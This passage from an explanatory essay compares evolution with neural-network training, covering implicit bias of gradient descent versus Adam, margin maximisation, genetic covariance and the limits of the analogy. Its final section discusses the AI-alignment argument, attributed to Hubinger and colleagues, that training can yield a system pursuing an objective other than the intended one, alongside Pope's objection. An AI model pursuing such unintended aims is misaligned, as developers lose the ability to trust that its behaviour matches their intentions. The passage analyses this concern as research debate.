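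The biological argument has limits that matter for behaviour. Johnston and colleagues expect little bias in traits that many genes affect, where populations already have plenty of variation. Clutch size is probably one of these traits. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a bias towards simple shapes in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are computer drawings that grow from a few numerical genes. It warns that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find. The tile result also doesn't contradict the gambit, since every 16-tile shape was an optimum and the bias determined which one the population reached.

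### Which perfect fit does training reach?

That question is more familiar in machine learning than in biology. A training procedure has an implicit bias if it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Daniel Soudry and colleagues analysed the standard case, a classifier that sorts examples into two groups, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017).

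Suppose again that a network has two parameters and labels a photograph a cat if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The training data are one cat, with (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1), and one dog, with (−2, −1). The network labels both correctly whenever 2w₁ + w₂ is positive, which is true for half of all directions of (w₁, w₂).

The usual loss for this task falls roughly as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the score in favour of the right answer. Larger parameters always give a larger m, so the loss can keep falling without ever reaching zero. Training therefore makes the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges, in this case to (2, 1) under gradient descent.

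This direction has the largest margin, meaning the line separating cats from dogs is as far as possible from the nearest example. The distance is 2.24 units, against 2.12 for the direction (1, 1) and 2 for (1, 0). With more examples, those nearest the line eventually determine the direction. Once one example has a score of 5 and another a score of 10, the second contributes less than 1% as much to the gradient as the first.

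*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why this matters when the inputs have more measurements than there are examples. Infinitely many directions then fit the data, but some are useless on new cases, where classifiers with large margins tend to do well. In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to a class of deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods, they found that margins kept growing after a network had stopped making mistakes on its training data.

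The solution depends on the optimizer. Adam gives both parameters steps of about the same size, so in the example it settles near (1, 1). For a new photograph with measurements (1, −1.5), the classifier trained with gradient descent gives a score of 0.5 and the one trained with Adam gives −0.5. Only one of them classifies the animal as a cat, although both give the same answers on all the training data.

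Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this for networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the parameter vector. Adam maximises it relative to the largest parameter in absolute value, and versions of the newer optimizer Muon maximise it relative to a mixture of measures of parameter size. The proof for Adam omits a small constant that the real algorithm includes, and it assumes that the step size shrinks over time.

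The choice of optimizer can affect which features a network learns. Photographs of cows usually include grass, so a network might learn to recognise grass instead of cows. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, tend to rely on the simplest feature that works, while those trained with Adam tend to use a richer set. Adam did better on six datasets with misleading features like the grass. The paper's proof covers a simplified version of Adam without momentum.

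This need not conflict with the finding by Mingard and colleagues that the starting distribution of parameters largely determined which rule a network learnt, with similar results for several optimizers. They argue that the preference for simplicity explains why large networks generalize at all, while the optimizer may affect how well they do it. They also suggest that much of the progress in large language models came from biases that the optimizer adds. Nobody has measured how much the preference for simplicity and the optimizer each contribute in a network of that size.

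Populations can have an implicit bias too. Suppose that the fitness of the invented birds depended only on wing length minus half of body mass, and the best value were one unit higher than the current one. Many combinations of wing length and body mass would be equally good. With the genetic correlation of 0.9, the birds would evolve wings 1.57 units longer and bodies 1.14 units heavier. With no correlation, they would evolve wings 0.8 units longer and bodies 0.4 units lighter. Both populations would be at an optimum, and an optimality model couldn't predict which optimum a population would reach.

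### What has no counterpart in training

Selection uses up the variation it acts on. An allele that rises in frequency from one half to 0.99 leaves its locus with 4% of its original variance, and the population then has to wait for mutation to supply more. Frank notes that this can take a long time after strong selection. Gradient descent does not have this problem. In the tiny network, the kernel depends only on the photographs, so training does not change it. Some optimization programs copy evolution by keeping a population of candidate solutions, but Frank describes how CMA-ES, one of the most popular, artificially maintains its variation to avoid running out.

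Ordinary training has no counterpart to heterozygote advantage either, or to the segregation load it causes in the case of the sickle-cell gene. Each training step starts from exactly the parameters that the last one produced, without mixing half of them with half of another network's, so a network that reaches the best setting can stay there. A network therefore fits Grafen's haploid assumption better than diploid organisms do, but it breaks his assumption of separate alleles for separate strategies, since almost every parameter affects many outputs.

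Another difference, which Frank points out, is that evolutionary processes set the covariance matrix that serves as the metric in nature, whereas the designer of an algorithm chooses it. A developer who finds that training is slow in one direction can switch optimizers or widen the network, but a population has to evolve out of the same difficulty.

Finally, populations may get stuck on a lower fitness peak or trail behind a moving optimum, but large networks routinely fit their training data perfectly, so they seldom miss the optimum on those data. It is usually harder to predict what a trained network will do with inputs outside those data, where the loss does not directly constrain its behavior. The closest genetic parallel is Schluter's suggestion that a population facing several peaks tends to climb the one nearest to g_max.

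### The comparison in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and writers on the subject often use human evolution as a warning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a system whose own objective differs from the one it was trained on, and gave humans as an example. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people choose to have few or no children. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022.

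Quintin Pope objected that selection acts on genes, which only set up a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training adjusts the network directly. He regards learning within a person's lifetime as the closer parallel to training.

The mechanism supports a narrow part of the warning. Training on some inputs changes the outputs for others through the kernel, and two optimizers can fit the same data but give different outputs for a new input, as they did for the cat. Success in training therefore doesn't determine how a system will behave outside it. This conclusion follows from facts about training alone, so Pope's objection doesn't affect it.

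His objection is stronger against estimates of how far an AI's aims would stray. How far human aims stray from reproductive success depends on genes, learning and an environment that changed faster than people could evolve. The kernel can't convert that distance into a prediction about a network, and it doesn't show that a trained network will have aims at all.
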